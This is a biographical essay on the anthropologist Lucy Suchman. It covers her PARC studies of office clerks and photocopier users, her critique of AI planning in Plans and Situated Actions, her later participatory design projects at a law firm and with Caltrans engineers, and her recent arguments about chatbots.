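# Lucy Suchman: her career from Xerox PARC to Lancaster University

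## From Berkeley to Xerox PARC: training and the accounting-office study

Lucy Suchman is an American anthropologist who studies how people work with machines and what the designers of those machines assume about people. She spent about two decades at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), the photocopier company Xerox's laboratory in California. In 2000 she became professor of the anthropology of science and technology at Lancaster University in England, where she is now professor emerita. In her best-known book, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which came out of her doctoral research at PARC, she disputed the view of human action then common in artificial intelligence. Her later work is about military uses of AI.

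Most of the dates below come from Suchman's *Curriculum Vitae*:

- 1968: enters the University of California, Berkeley
- 1972: bachelor's degree in social and cultural anthropology
- 1977: master's degree in the same field
- 1978: summer research assistant at PARC
- 1979–1984: research intern at PARC
- 1984: doctorate from Berkeley; joins PARC's research staff
- 1989–2000: principal scientist at PARC and head of its Work Practice and Technology research area
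- 2000: professor at Lancaster, later emerita

Her Lancaster University staff profile, *Professor Lucy Suchman*, gives the length of her time at PARC as twenty years, while other biographies give 22. The difference probably comes from where the count starts. In *Consuming Anthropology*, a chapter on anthropologists in industry, Suchman dates her first summer job at PARC to 1978, which makes 22 years by 2000. Counting from the internship makes 21, and twenty may be a rounded figure.

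### What she took from Berkeley

Berkeley in the late 1960s and 1970s was in turmoil over the Vietnam War and race. In an interview recorded in 1999 and published the next year as *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability of these institutions*, Suchman (2000) said that she, like other students there, had been preoccupied with the major American institutions and what was wrong with them. Her training gave her a way to think about such institutions and a reason to study one firsthand.

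In a conversation published as *If You Want to Understand the Big Issues, You Need to Understand...* (Suchman, Gerst and Krämer, 2019), Suchman traced her way of thinking to a course by the sociologist Herbert Blumer, who spent a whole term on George Herbert Mead's *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934). Blumer's approach, symbolic interactionism, holds that people act on the meanings things have for them and work out those meanings by interacting with one another. Through fellow students she then came to ethnomethodology, Harold Garfinkel's approach to sociology, which studies the everyday methods people use to produce social order and make sense to each other. She had no contact with Garfinkel at this stage, but she read his *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) and found it difficult.

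Garfinkel argued that people continually produce social structure through their activities. Conventional sociology had treated that structure as something that lay behind those activities and explained them. Garfinkel's view appealed to Suchman partly on political grounds. She reasoned that if people produce an institution every day, they could produce it differently.

One chapter of Garfinkel's book bears directly on Suchman's first study at PARC. It argues that a psychiatric clinic had good organisational reasons for keeping records that looked bad to researchers who wanted to use them as data. Suchman and colleagues conclude from it that there is no universal standard for a good record, and that a record's quality depends on what the people who make and use it need it for.

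She also learned conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, including how speakers detect and repair misunderstandings. Conversation analysis and ethnomethodology share a history, but Suchman regards the first as a method with procedures a student can learn and the second as more of a sensibility, which Garfinkel resisted turning into instructions. She combined both with ethnography, anthropology's practice of spending long periods among people and recording what they do in their ordinary setting.

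Suchman's reason for studying a large institution came from anthropology. She had been drawn to the study of Native Americans, but she began to feel, given the history, that another anthropologist was the last thing they needed. It seemed better to study the organisations with power over them, such as the Bureau of Indian Affairs. Anthropologists at the time called this "studying up". They had mostly studied colonised peoples abroad and minorities at home, and some now argued that they should also study elites and powerful organisations. In an essay for Anthropology News, Jeanette Blomberg, an anthropologist who later worked with Suchman at PARC, credits Laura Nader with making this call in 1972.

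### Into Xerox

For her doctorate, Suchman decided to study a large corporation. She recalled that people with her background saw corporations as black boxes, "monolithic, undifferentiated, problematic institutions". She wanted to know what daily life inside one was like for people in different positions, and how their ordinary activities added up to something big and powerful. She had no contacts in any company. One of her professors sent her to Eleanor Wynn, an anthropologist already working at PARC, who had many interviews, an unfinished dissertation and too much to do. Wynn hired her as a research assistant. Suchman transcribed the interviews, wrote a paper with Wynn, and got to know people at the laboratory, which took her on as a summer intern in 1979. She later said that she went to PARC because it was Xerox and had little interest in its being a research centre.

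Xerox set up PARC in 1970, when the company was uneasy about its position in a coming "office of the future". Gross and Suchman (2021) record in *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* that academics founded and largely staffed the laboratory, with some government money, particularly from the Pentagon's research agency, and that it was open and academic in spirit in Suchman's early years there. Its researchers already used equipment that most offices would not see for years. In *A Sociotechnical Exchange, Redux*, Suchman (2021) describes transcribing conversations in 1980 on an Alto, a computer developed at PARC, with a PARC text editor, at a time when the laboratory shared the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, with only a handful of universities.

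Social scientists were scarce at PARC. Gross and Suchman report that when people there talked about interdisciplinary research, they meant research involving computer scientists, computational linguists, physicists and cognitive psychologists. Suchman's explanation is that cognitive psychologists already fitted in because they studied the individual mind as a processor of information, which is close to how a computer scientist thinks about a program. Anthropologists and sociologists had no such ready-made place because they studied what goes on between people. Another, simpler reason may be that the first anthropologists came in through one manager, on summer contracts.

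That manager was Jeff Rulifson, a computer scientist who ran the Office Research Group. According to Suchman, he was unhappy with the models of office work that consulting firms were selling to Xerox, had been reading the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, and knocked on doors at Berkeley in 1976 until he found Wynn. The next summer he placed three more graduate students in Xerox sales offices for six weeks. He suspected that earlier office machines had failed because their designers thought only about one user and one machine, and ignored how people in an office work together. The students' report stressed that clerks had to make decisions on their own, so this part of what Suchman would argue was already circulating at PARC. Even so, Blomberg recalls in Anthropology News that an anthropologist at PARC was still "highly unusual" when she arrived in 1982.

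### The accounting office

Suchman never wrote the dissertation on everyday life at Xerox. The computer scientists around her in the Office Research Group were modelling office procedures in order to design office information systems. Suchman recalled that they assumed procedural office work was ready-made for automation, because computers also carry out instructions step by step. Her reading in ethnomethodology made her doubt this, so she decided to find the most routine office work she could and examine how it was and was not like a program. Her pilot study was of PARC's accounting office, which processed staff expense reports and paid suppliers.

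She did the fieldwork in the summer of 1979, wrote it up that September as an internal report, and published it four years later in a computing journal. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), Suchman traced the computer scientists' assumption back to Frederick Taylor's *Scientific Management* of 1911. Taylor wanted managers to plan and workers to execute, with written procedures connecting the two. On that view, whatever clerks do beyond the procedure looks like a defect in either the specification or the clerk. Suchman proposed treating the gap between a procedure and the work of carrying it out as "an irremediable fact", a special case of the gap between any rule and the occasions on which people use it. The research question was then what "procedures" are for the people who work with them.

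She did a case study of a single episode. She audio-taped talk in the office and transcribed it, marking overlaps, drawn-out sounds and places where a speaker broke off. She thought interviews would not work because people tidy up their work when asked to describe it, and she wanted the order in which things had actually happened. She chose accounting partly because it should favour the view she was arguing against. An accounting office has much more explicit standards for its records than a clinic or a welfare office, and ties them closely to set methods.

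Although she also watched clerks handle expense reports, the example in the paper is a supplier's bill. When everything goes smoothly, a purchase moves through seven steps:

1. The procurement office issues a purchase order and sends copies to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office.
2. Accounting puts its copy in a temporary file.
3. The receiving department ticks off the goods as they arrive and sends accounting a copy of the ticked list.
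4. The supplier's invoice comes in the mail, and a clerk matches it with the order and the list.
5. The clerk checks prices, quantities, sales tax and the various reference numbers.
6. If nothing is amiss, the clerk starts the payment.
7. The clerk attaches all three documents to a copy of the cheque and puts them in the paid file.

In the case Suchman describes, the office received by mail a past-due invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The clerk, whom she calls K, could not pay it until the office had established that the supplier's claim was legitimate. The purchase order was missing from the files. The receiving department had ticked all eight items as delivered, but the paid file held invoices only for items 3 and 8. There was no record of payment for items 1, 2, 4 and 5, yet the supplier maintained that only items 6 and 7 were still unpaid.

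K and her supervisor, R, agreed that there must be another payment somewhere. R went through the record of past payments to the supplier while K went back over the papers they had already pulled. Someone at the supplier had told K on the phone that a number on the past-due bill marked it as the third invoice on the order. K already had invoices for item 3 and item 8, and the past-due bill made three, so perhaps no invoice was missing. Then she noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page, with no first page attached. It included $117 in tax, too much for the three units of item 8, listed at $156. The missing page must have listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the office had already paid for them along with item 8. This also explained why packing slips for all five items were attached to what looked like a bill for one.

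R told K to phone the supplier and offer to pay for items 6 and 7 in exchange for page one. They acted as though the record were complete and filled in the documents afterwards. Suchman insists that this is not faking. The office has to pay what it owes, and it has to keep files that an outside auditor can open at random and read as the history of an orderly transaction. The standard procedure describes how the file should look at the end. The clerks decide how to get there, which in this case took detective work, a phone call and some mental arithmetic.

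The past-due invoice is a persuasive example, but it is only one, and by definition something has already gone wrong with it. A defender of automation could reply that most invoices match at step 4, that a program can pay those, and that people are needed only for the exceptions. The paper gives no count of smooth and troubled cases that would rebut this. Suchman called the study preliminary and meant it to be suggestive, but made a stronger claim in the interview sixteen years after publication, saying that clerks had to improvise continuously to follow the procedure at all, not just depart from it now and then. That claim relies much more on Garfinkel's general argument about rules than on the example of K and R.

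Her advice to designers does not depend on it. They could build a system that treats office work as executing steps, but clerks would then have to do all the interpreting before they typed anything in. She favoured building a tool that helps clerks with the interpreting, and wrote that "full automation is neither possible nor desirable".

### How clerks and computer scientists took it

The accounting staff were puzzled by her at first. People who study work have often come to time it, and Suchman had to persuade the office that she was not an efficiency expert and assumed they were competent. She recalled that, unprompted, they would have described the job as "Oh, I just process expense reports". When she suggested that they were struggling with cases and making each one consistent with company policy, they agreed that this was what their work was about. The evidence is thin, because it is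 her own recollection, twenty years later, of people agreeing with a description she had offered them. She also doubted that any of them ever read the paper. Its acknowledgements do confirm that they were puzzled, since she thanks them for putting up with her "somewhat incomprehensible" interest in tedious detail.

According to Suchman, researchers in office automation had their own reason for liking the study. They reasoned that if office work rested on knowledge, office systems needed knowledge in them. They therefore took the study to justify a move from modelling procedures to knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with encoding facts so that a program can reason with them. A 1980 paper by Richard Fikes and Austin Henderson, *On Supporting the Use of Procedures in Office Work*, supports her account. Both men worked at PARC, and Suchman credits them with teaching her about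 system design. In the paper, they thank her and Wynn for helping to "open our eyes", cite the internal report, and reject the idea that clerks execute procedures as computers do.

Fikes and Henderson's main example, taken from Wynn, is a customer who wanted supplies for a Xerox copier but could give no address for it because it was on an ocean-going barge. The order clerk wrote down a phone number to call at delivery time, and the billing clerk then called the same number to find out whether California sales tax applied. Fikes and Henderson also answered the point about exceptions, arguing that the division between routine and exceptional cases was artificial and that computer systems had helped to create it. Many cases, they argued, looked routine only because somebody had made them fit before entering them.

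Fikes and Henderson agreed with Suchman up to this point, but they proposed replacing the procedure with a plan. They drew on AI programs that start from a goal, work out steps towards it, check each step as they go and replan when one fails. Fikes had helped to write one of these programs for robots. An office system that stored the goal behind every step could help a clerk find another route when the usual one was blocked. They did not expect the machine to do all this alone, since in an office "truly anything may become relevant", and they wanted clerk and computer to work as partners. Still, they used a study of how loosely instructions fit the work to argue for better plans. Suchman went on to examine in her dissertation whether people's actions follow plans in the first place.

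## The photocopier study and the book Plans and Situated Actions

Around 1981 the people who supported one of Xerox's new photocopiers told PARC that users found it "too complicated". The complaint came with no details, and it bewildered the copier's designers, since even an elaborate photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman and her colleague Austin Henderson visited offices that had one. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), the version of her dissertation that PARC issued as a report, puts the time spent watching new users at about twenty hours. She came away convinced that the complaint was justified, but she was as confused as the users and would need video to find out what was going wrong.

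PARC installed one of the copiers in its own building. Suchman's colleagues there had built an expert system to coach the copier's users through a video display. An expert system is a program that applies encoded rules and knowledge to give advice in a narrow field. The user first filled in a form about the original (was it bound, was it on standard paper?) and the copies (how many, on both sides, stapled?). The program used the answers to select a plan for the job, which it presented one screen at a time. The last instruction on each screen called for an action the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover, and that action brought up the next screen.

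For copying a page of a bound document, the program's procedure ran like this:

1. Set the control panel.
2. Tell the user to raise the document handler.
3. Tell the user to place the original face down and slide the document cover over it.
4. Make the copier ready.
5. Tell the user to press Start.
6. Complete the printing.

After each change, the program began at step 6 of the list and worked backwards until it found a requirement that the copier did not yet meet, then showed the instruction for that step. This spared people instructions they had already followed. One pair restarted a job because they wanted the copies reduced in size. Their document was still on the glass with the cover closed, so the display went straight to Start, as they had expected. The program had only checked the cover and had no record of their first attempt.

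### The planning model

The design was based on the planning model, a view common in AI around 1980. On this view, acting means forming a goal, deriving a plan and carrying it out, and understanding others means inferring their plans. A planning program describes every action by what must be true beforehand, what will be true afterwards, and which smaller actions make it up.

Suchman took her main examples from the Stanford Research Institute. Its robot Shakey, which moved boxes between rooms, ran on STRIPS, a planner that Fikes had helped to write. STRIPS looked for actions that would produce the goal, treated their preconditions as new goals, and worked back to the robot's starting position. A second program, PLANEX, monitored the plan's execution on the assumption that Shakey had made each move. After each move, it added a small allowance for error to its estimate of the robot's position,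 and when the total grew too large, a camera checked where Shakey was. A later system, NOAH, gave instructions to a human apprentice and asked whether each was done. It took a "yes" as proof that the person had understood the instruction and carried it out correctly.

The model treated other people as part of the actor's surroundings, so their actions were further conditions to respond to. Understanding those actions meant recognising the plans behind them. Suchman thought researchers were conflating two meanings of "plan", an observer's way of making sense of an action and the mechanism in someone's head that produced it. Speaking of "recognising" a plan assumes the second meaning, because it implies that the plan existed before anyone attributed it to the person.

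### First-time users on video

Suchman filmed people who had never used the system, since its designers meant it to be self-explanatory. She encouraged them to come in pairs because two people doing a job together have to tell each other what they think is happening, so she got a running commentary without asking for one. She chose tasks she had seen cause trouble in offices, such as making five two-sided copies of a bound document, and then left the users alone.

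Suchman does not say in her chapter on method how many sessions there were. The labels on the published excerpts all begin with 20, 21 or 22, and the same exchange appears once under 21 and once under 210, so the excerpts may come from as few as three sessions.

Suchman transcribed the tapes in four columns. The first held the users' words and actions that the copier could not detect, the second held those it could detect, the third held the copier's responses, and the fourth held the designers' rationale. The user and the machine shared only the middle two columns.

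In the example below, two people wanted four copies of an unbound document several pages long. Older copiers took pages one at a time, but this one had a feeder that took the whole stack. The screen displayed an instruction to load all the originals, but there is no sign that the two read it.

| Users: not detectable | Users: detectable | Copier's response | Designers' rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
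| They load only the first page | Paper enters the feeder | Screen: press Start | The originals are loaded |
| They search the machine for a Start button, then find it on the screen | They select Start | It prints four copies. Screen: remove the originals | The job is complete |
| One asks whether it made four of the first page, checks the screen and says "Okay" | Nothing | No change | None |
| She is making room for page two | The first page leaves the feeder | Screen: remove the copies | The originals are out, so the copies come next |
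| She asks whether the screen says to put page two in yet | Page two enters the feeder | Screen: remove the originals | An original is in the feeder |
| She takes this to mean the page she has just moved | Nothing | No change | None |

By the end, the users were stuck. They had put in page two and expected the copier to act next, but the program treated the job as finished except that someone had to remove an original. A bystander who knew the machine would have caught the mistake at the third row, when one of the users said aloud what she thought had happened. The sensors registered paper in the feeder, but not speech or the number of pages. The screen she checked showed that the copies had been made, which was true whether the job was finished or page two still had to be copied.

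Suchman used the term "garden path" for this kind of trouble, in which a mistake goes unnoticed when it happens and its source is hard to find by the time it surfaces. The obvious fix is a sensor that counts pages. She conceded that such a test was easy to imagine here, but answered that it would only substitute for hearing what the users said, and that other versions of the problem would be harder to test for. Her answer is reasonable, but it implies that much of the trouble came from how little the copier could sense, so a program with a plan and better sensors might have done well.

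Other pairs ran into trouble because they treated the display as a partner in conversation. They took a new instruction as confirmation of what they had just done, and a long pause as a sign that something was missing. This usually worked, but it failed when people closed the whole hinged lid, the "Bound Document Aid", instead of the small document cover inside it. Closing the lid undid an earlier step, so the display again showed the instruction to open it. Nothing in ordinary conversation works like this, and some users took the old instruction for a new one and repeated the steps. One pair concluded that their document must be lying badly on the glass, which the copier could not detect.

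Users could also see a fault where there was none. To make five copies of a bound document, the copier first had to produce one unbound master. A pair who saw a single sheet come out thought the job had failed and asked what to do. The instruction on the display was to carry on, which was correct but did not answer their question.

Another pair had already made their master and wanted to redo the copies. The form still listed the document as bound, so the display sent them back to the beginning. One of them suggested opening and closing the lid: "Maybe it'll think we're done." It didn't work, although Suchman notes that it would have if they had also opened and closed the document cover. In the end they changed their answer about whether the document was bound, with one of them saying "Not anymore".

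### What she put in place of the planning model

Suchman argued instead that people work out their actions in response to particular circumstances, which she called situated action. She accepted that plans are useful, but as one resource among others. Her best-known example, from the 1987 book, is a canoeist who studies a set of rapids from above and plans a route down. The plan may help the canoeist start in the best position, but once in the water they have to respond to the current with whatever skill they have.

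In the planning model, vagueness in a plan was a defect to be fixed by adding detail. Suchman argued that plans have to be vague because people cannot foresee the circumstances in which they will carry them out. She also argued that a plan is misleading as a later account of what people did, because it leaves out everything they did that was not in the plan. She borrowed the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man with a shopping list. The list specifies what he should bring home, but not which aisle to try first or how to choose between brands.

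Suchman applied the same reasoning to mutual intelligibility, the shared understanding that people build moment by moment as they interact. She argued that conversation works because people keep noticing and correcting misunderstandings, whereas the planning model holds that two people understand each other when each recognises the other's plan. People make these corrections with the same resources they use when nothing is wrong. The copier's users had all of these resources with each other but almost none with the machine.

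The dissertation opens by comparing two navigators. The European charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, has a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars. He can at any moment point to where he is going, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman claimed that all action, however planned, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. The story is memorable but not very helpful, since it suggests that some peoples plan and others improvise, which was not her view.

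The tapes show that a program goes wrong when it treats its own plan as the user's, which is a narrower conclusion than the theory. They can't establish that no plan ever determines what somebody does. A psychologist could accept every transcript and still hold that the users had plans of their own, which the copier failed to recognise.

### The reception in AI

Suchman's adviser was the anthropologist Gerald Berreman, whose retelling of the navigator story she used. The other members of her committee were John Gumperz, who studied language in social interaction, and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI. Dreyfus sent the thesis to Garfinkel, whose work had shaped it. Cambridge University Press published the book in 1987.

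Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT were criticizing planning from within AI. Chapman's *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1987) proved that planning in a standard formulation is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every case. Together they wrote Pengi, a program that played an arcade game without constructing plans. It chose each move based on what was happening around its penguin. In *What Are Plans For?* (1990), they argued that a plan is less like a computer program than like directions from a friend, which the traveller has to interpret on the way. This view is very close to Suchman's.

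The most prominent objection came from Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993). Simon had helped found AI and, with Allen Newell, had formulated the classic version of the planning model. Vera and Simon argued that a program can respond flexibly to its surroundings and still work by manipulating symbols, which they defined as patterns that stand for things. They concluded that Pengi was also a symbolic system by this definition, and that situated action gave no reason to abandon symbolic models.

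Suchman replied in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. She objected that Vera and Simon had merged several research programmes into one position, and said she had never denied that people use plans and symbols, but was asking how they use them. The two sides were largely arguing about different things. Vera and Simon were right that nothing in the copier study rules out a symbolic model of situated action. But they define a symbol so broadly that almost any working program would count as symbolic, and a symbolic model in their sense need not contain anything like the plans Suchman had criticised.

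### The green button

By Suchman's own account, the copier she studied already had a big green copy button, which Xerox's advertising used to suggest that copying took a single press. Her research was about everything else the user had to work out. A popular story instead says that she advised Xerox to add the button after watching people struggle with a copier.

Suchman has dated this copier to the late 1980s, which must be a mistake. The complaint reached PARC around 1981, and her dissertation cites her November 1982 working paper on the same machine.

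### Human-Machine Reconfigurations

In 2007 Suchman published a second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*. It reprints the original text with new notes and adds her replies to critics and chapters on software agents, robots and other machines that designers had since presented as lifelike or sociable.

In the 1980s Suchman had compared what people and machines could each draw on in an interaction. In the new chapters, from 2007, she also asked how engineers, demonstrations and films make a machine look like an independent agent, and whose work this hides. When she visited Kismet, an MIT robot head with expressive features that appeared to converse in widely shown videos, nobody in her party could get a coherent response from it. A single visit is limited evidence, but it gave her a reason to ask how much the robot's sociability depended on practised partners and film editing.

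### Computers that chat

Suchman has since applied the argument to chatbots. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (Suchman, October 2026), she returned to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, and to her own earlier work. She argues that the important differences between people and machines have persisted through large changes in technique. People build mutual intelligibility together in an open world that they share. In her view, the capacities this requires are "incomputable" because they cannot be translated into digital input. She also uses the phrase "computational sensorium", which had already appeared in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021), where she traced the idea to Claude Shannon's 1949 mathematical theory of communication.

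Much of what went wrong at the copier came from the limits of 1980s systems, which had fixed screens, kept no history of the interaction and couldn't hear a question. Current conversational models take speech and images as well as text, keep track of what the user said earlier, ask for clarification and rephrase explanations that didn't work. A model with a microphone and a camera on the feeder could hear the user ask whether the copier had made four copies of the first page, and tell her to load the rest together. Researchers are building such assistants. *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (2025) draws on work with users to build one that combines several kinds of input to help people through tasks, and applies findings about human collaboration to it.

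Suchman's point about access still holds in a weaker form. A model can use only what it receives as input, and a typed chat gives it no information about the paper tray or the user's puzzled face unless the user describes them. In his conference talk *The Prompt Is Still a Punch Card* (2026), the software engineer Ted Johnson complains that submitting a complete request and waiting for the answer leaves people to manage the interaction themselves. This design is common, but designers can change it.

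Her observations about users have held up better. People using the copier took the next screen as a sign that it had understood them, and a fluent reply is far more persuasive than a screen. *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, which draws on Suchman, places language models in a tradition that includes divination, horoscopes and ELIZA, in which people supply much of the meaning themselves. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick describes a recent case in which the biologist Richard Dawkins showed the model Claude a novel he was writing, found its understanding "so subtle, so sensitive", and told it that it was conscious. Gleick thinks Dawkins was taken in, but a poor inference about consciousness doesn't show that Claude misunderstood the novel.

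A critic can use Suchman's own standard against the title of her essay. In her dissertation, interaction meant responding to what the other party did, and finding and repairing misunderstandings. Current models do this, often well. If they still can't chat, they must lack a capacity whose absence need not show in their side of a conversation, and it is hard to see what evidence would count for or against that.

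Suchman had already asked in 1985 whether a device that behaved just like an intelligent actor would be intelligent. She set the question aside as "somewhat moot" because nobody could build a device that even appeared to behave that way. She suggested that the difficulty of simulating meaningful action might protect people from "false impressions of success". It no longer protects them, so the case for a lasting difference between people and machines now has to rest on what it means to share a world with someone. The 2026 essay also calls for attention to the people and economic interests responsible for what these systems do, a demand that would still apply even if the machines could chat.

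## The Work Practice and Technology group at PARC, 1989 to 2000

The people Suchman filmed at the copier were doing tasks she had chosen for them. She came to think that she had to study machines where people used them for their own work. A large grant from Steelcase, an office-furniture company in a research partnership with PARC, let her hire a team to observe ground operations at San Jose airport. In 1989, towards the end of that project, she formed a research area at PARC called Work Practice and Technology.

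### Anthropologists and computer scientists

Suchman had mentored Jeanette Blomberg as she settled in at PARC. According to Szymanski and Whalen, in *Work Practice Analysis at Xerox*, Blomberg had been the resident anthropologist for Trillium, a tool that Xerox's designers used to mock up the controls of copiers and printers, and had watched its community of users grow across the company.

Julian Orr, a PARC technician who became an anthropologist, studied the people who repaired Xerox's copiers. He observed that individual machines had quirks no manual covered, and that technicians shared what they learned by telling stories over lunch or while collecting parts. In 1992 he ran a trial in Denver that gave technicians two-way radios so they could swap tips without meeting. *Field Work in the Tribal Office* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) reported that all of Xerox's American service staff had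 radios or mobile phones by then.

Brigitte Jordan, another anthropologist, first came to PARC in 1981 on sabbatical and joined the staff full time in 1988. That year she and Suchman published a paper comparing high-tech childbirth with office automation. They argued that both ignored the long-standing practical knowledge of the people involved.

Two computer scientists worked on the group's prototypes. Randall Trigg led the building, and David Levy joined him on the last of the three projects described below. Without them, the anthropologists could only have offered designers recommendations. In her August 1999 interview, Suchman said that having a working system to show made it much easier to talk to technologists. She said it also forced the group to deal with difficulties that "you could just wave your hands about" if you had nothing to build.

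### The airport operations room

Each airline at San Jose had an operations room that coordinated the work around its planes at the gate. A few people sat together there, working to a timetable. They used communications equipment, computers and documents to deal all day with gate agents, baggage handlers and others elsewhere. Suchman chose the site because it combined so much technology with so many activities.

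Her team included Charles and Marjorie Goodwin, specialists in the close analysis of interaction. Charles Goodwin had shown that a speaker and a listener build even a single sentence together. The anthropologist Jean Lave advised the project. Suchman said it lasted about three years, though other accounts give two. MIT Technology Review dates its start to 1989, but Suchman said it was nearly over by then.

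The main finding was that the operations room's "information system" consisted of many devices that each gave only part of the picture, and that the staff read them together. A screen, a sheet of paper and a message from the gate might all concern the same plane, and combining them took someone who knew the work. The Goodwins pursued this in an essay on how the staff looked at planes, subtitled *Seeing as a Situated Activity*.

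The team built nothing at the airport. Suchman described the project as open-ended basic research, intended to develop her methods and her ideas about technology in use. Staff combined their sources differently as each case required, which gives reasons to expect trouble with a single display that combined everything. An airline could still have read the same finding as a case for such a display, and the team did not try one out.

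### From criticism to participatory design

Until then, Suchman had mostly told designers what was wrong with their assumptions. She found an alternative in participatory design, which academic computer scientists in Scandinavia had practised for years, developing systems in the workplace with the people who would use them. She said this gave her a way to move "from being a critic to having a proactive alternative agenda".

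In *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production*, Suchman (2000) called the usual way of designing technology "design from nowhere". She argued that designers don't specify their own position or identify the users they deliver solutions to, partly because the manufacturer wants a product it can sell anywhere. Her alternative, "located accountability", drew on the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who argued that all knowledge comes from a particular position and that this makes people responsible for what they claim to know. Suchman extended this responsibility to what people build. She also argued that design continues after delivery, because those who install, adapt and maintain a system are still working out what it will be.

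Her group practised a constrained version of this. In the Utopia project, Scandinavian researchers had developed systems with graphic workers at a Swedish newspaper and had few prior commitments to any particular technology. Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg (1994) acknowledged in *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* that they, by contrast, came with technologies that Xerox was developing and picked a workplace partly because it seemed likely to suit those technologies.

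Suchman also helped organise the 1988 conference on computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how groups work together through computers. She then helped start the participatory design conference, which first met in 1990 and then every other year.

### The law firm

The group next spent about two years, in the early 1990s, at a large law firm in Silicon Valley. The firm's corporate lawyers tried never to draft a document from scratch. They searched their own files for an earlier one of the same kind or went "wandering the halls" to ask colleagues. One lawyer, whom the researchers call M, kept a four-drawer cabinet of documents to use as models and helped others find what they needed in it.

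M's use of the cabinet was unpredictable, so the researchers left a video camera in his office and asked him to record himself. They scanned 862 documents, about a quarter of the cabinet, and built a search program that displayed pages as thumbnails. The thumbnails were too small to read, but the lawyers could recognise a memo or a financial statement from its layout. M had the program for just over two weeks and began using the camera to complain about the program's speed and request new features.

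Search programs skip words such as "and" and "the", which occur in every document. The group learned that "corporation" and "agreement" were just as useless for telling this firm's documents apart. When Xerox developers watched a video of another lawyer criticising the search results, one developer proposed giving each collection its own list of words to skip. A lawyer who loved the prototype raised a harder problem, telling M, "I need it with your files in it". Blomberg and colleagues wondered whether the files would be as useful to others without M there to guide them.

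On the litigation side, a case could involve hundreds of thousands of documents from a client's files, some of which the firm had to hand over to its opponents. Ideally the work went like this:

1. Staff give every page a number.
2. Junior lawyers pick out the documents that the other side is entitled to see.
3. Temporary workers, the document coders, record each of these documents in a database, by type, date, names and so on.
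4. Paralegals search the database and use the results to find the paper originals.

A senior lawyer told the researchers that for the third step, coding the documents, "ideally, you hire chimpanzees". The researchers had never seen the coding done during their time with the firm's lawyers. When they went to look, they found an office of temporary workers, many with degrees, doing work that took a good deal of judgement. A box held hundreds of loose or clipped pages, and the coders had to read enough of each page to decide where one document ended and the next began. If an agreement was written on one day, signed on another and faxed on a third, the coder had to decide which date a lawyer would probably search for.

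Suchman compared the work of one lawyer with that of one coder and found that the lawyer did many mundane tasks, while the coder did a lot of reasoning about the case. She recognized that the jobs differed, since the lawyer had years of training and a different relationship to the case. But she argued that each job contained both kinds of work, so the firm could not explain the difference between the two people by calling one a knowledge worker and the other a routine worker. She and the coders' supervisor both thought the coder could probably have done more of the lawyer's work with a better chance to get to know the case. Suchman returned to this distinction between "knowledge" and "routine" work in *Making a case* (2000).

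The group designed a system in which coders would mark up names on the paper documents, software would read the marks and fill in part of the database form, and the coders would check and complete it. The firm's director of technology then told the researchers that management was considering closing the coding office and sending the documents to the Philippines, and asked them not to tell the supervisor. They kept the secret, but arranged to present their findings to the director and went over the presentation with the supervisor first, so that they could speak partly on her behalf. The coders meanwhile cut their costs by typing straight into the database, and by 1994 their jobs seemed safe for the time being. The researchers hoped that their presentation had helped, but could not show that it had.

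The study is a good argument against treating coders as typists but a weaker one against automating their work, because it assumes that software cannot supply the judgement coding requires. Language models can now go through a box of scanned pages and work out where one letter ends and the next begins. In Anthropology News in 2018, Blomberg observed that companies had turned their attention to automating knowledge work as well. She still held that it was hard to separate the task a machine could do from everything else people did to get the work done.

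### The bridge engineers

In 1996 the group began a project with the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans), a big Xerox customer. About half a dozen engineers in Oakland were designing a replacement bridge over the Carquinez Strait, at the north-eastern end of San Francisco Bay. The researchers followed them to meetings and public hearings, interviewed them, and sat with them at their workstations.

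The engineers kept their letters, memos, reports and permits in three-ring binders, arranged by a standard classification scheme. In *Moving document collections online*, Trigg, Blomberg and Suchman (1999) described the everyday problems with this filing system and the prototype they built to move it onto computers. The prototype supported scanning, coding and searching through a web page. Software that turned scanned pages into text could not process the drawings, photographs and handwriting that appeared throughout the files, so the prototype could also search for visual elements of a page, such as a signature or a letterhead. An engineer could call up every letter she had signed in a given month, with a list of the people she had written to. The team applied for patents on these features in late 1997. By August 1999 the prototype held about 2,000 documents, and the engineers were adding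 new ones as they arrived.

The engineers and researchers both gave their time, with no money exchanged, and the researchers promised only an experimental system. Suchman enjoyed having something useful to offer after years of "just hanging around" while other people worked. She acknowledged that the relationship was still lopsided, because the engineers did not study the researchers in return. She was also writing papers for other audiences about parts of the engineers' work, such as the public hearings, that had little to do with the prototype.

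### What Xerox got out of it

Product staff liked the projects but did little with them. Suchman described a pattern in which people from Xerox's product division became "tremendously excited", said everyone must work together, and then disappeared. Either they had to return to their immediate work or Xerox had given them another job.

This happened at the law firm even though everyone was willing. M's prototype ran on a Unix workstation, while the firm used PCs, so his colleagues could not connect to it. The group hoped to load his documents into an early version of a Xerox product that did run on PCs. M and the developers agreed, but the developers had deadlines and could not spare the resources. When people told Suchman that ethnography was too slow for product development, she replied that her group was usually the one waiting, for products that came late or changed direction.

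She also criticized research culture. PARC's computer scientists traditionally used what they built, so PARC was the easiest place to test it. Researchers also got little reward for the extra work of making a prototype usable by others.

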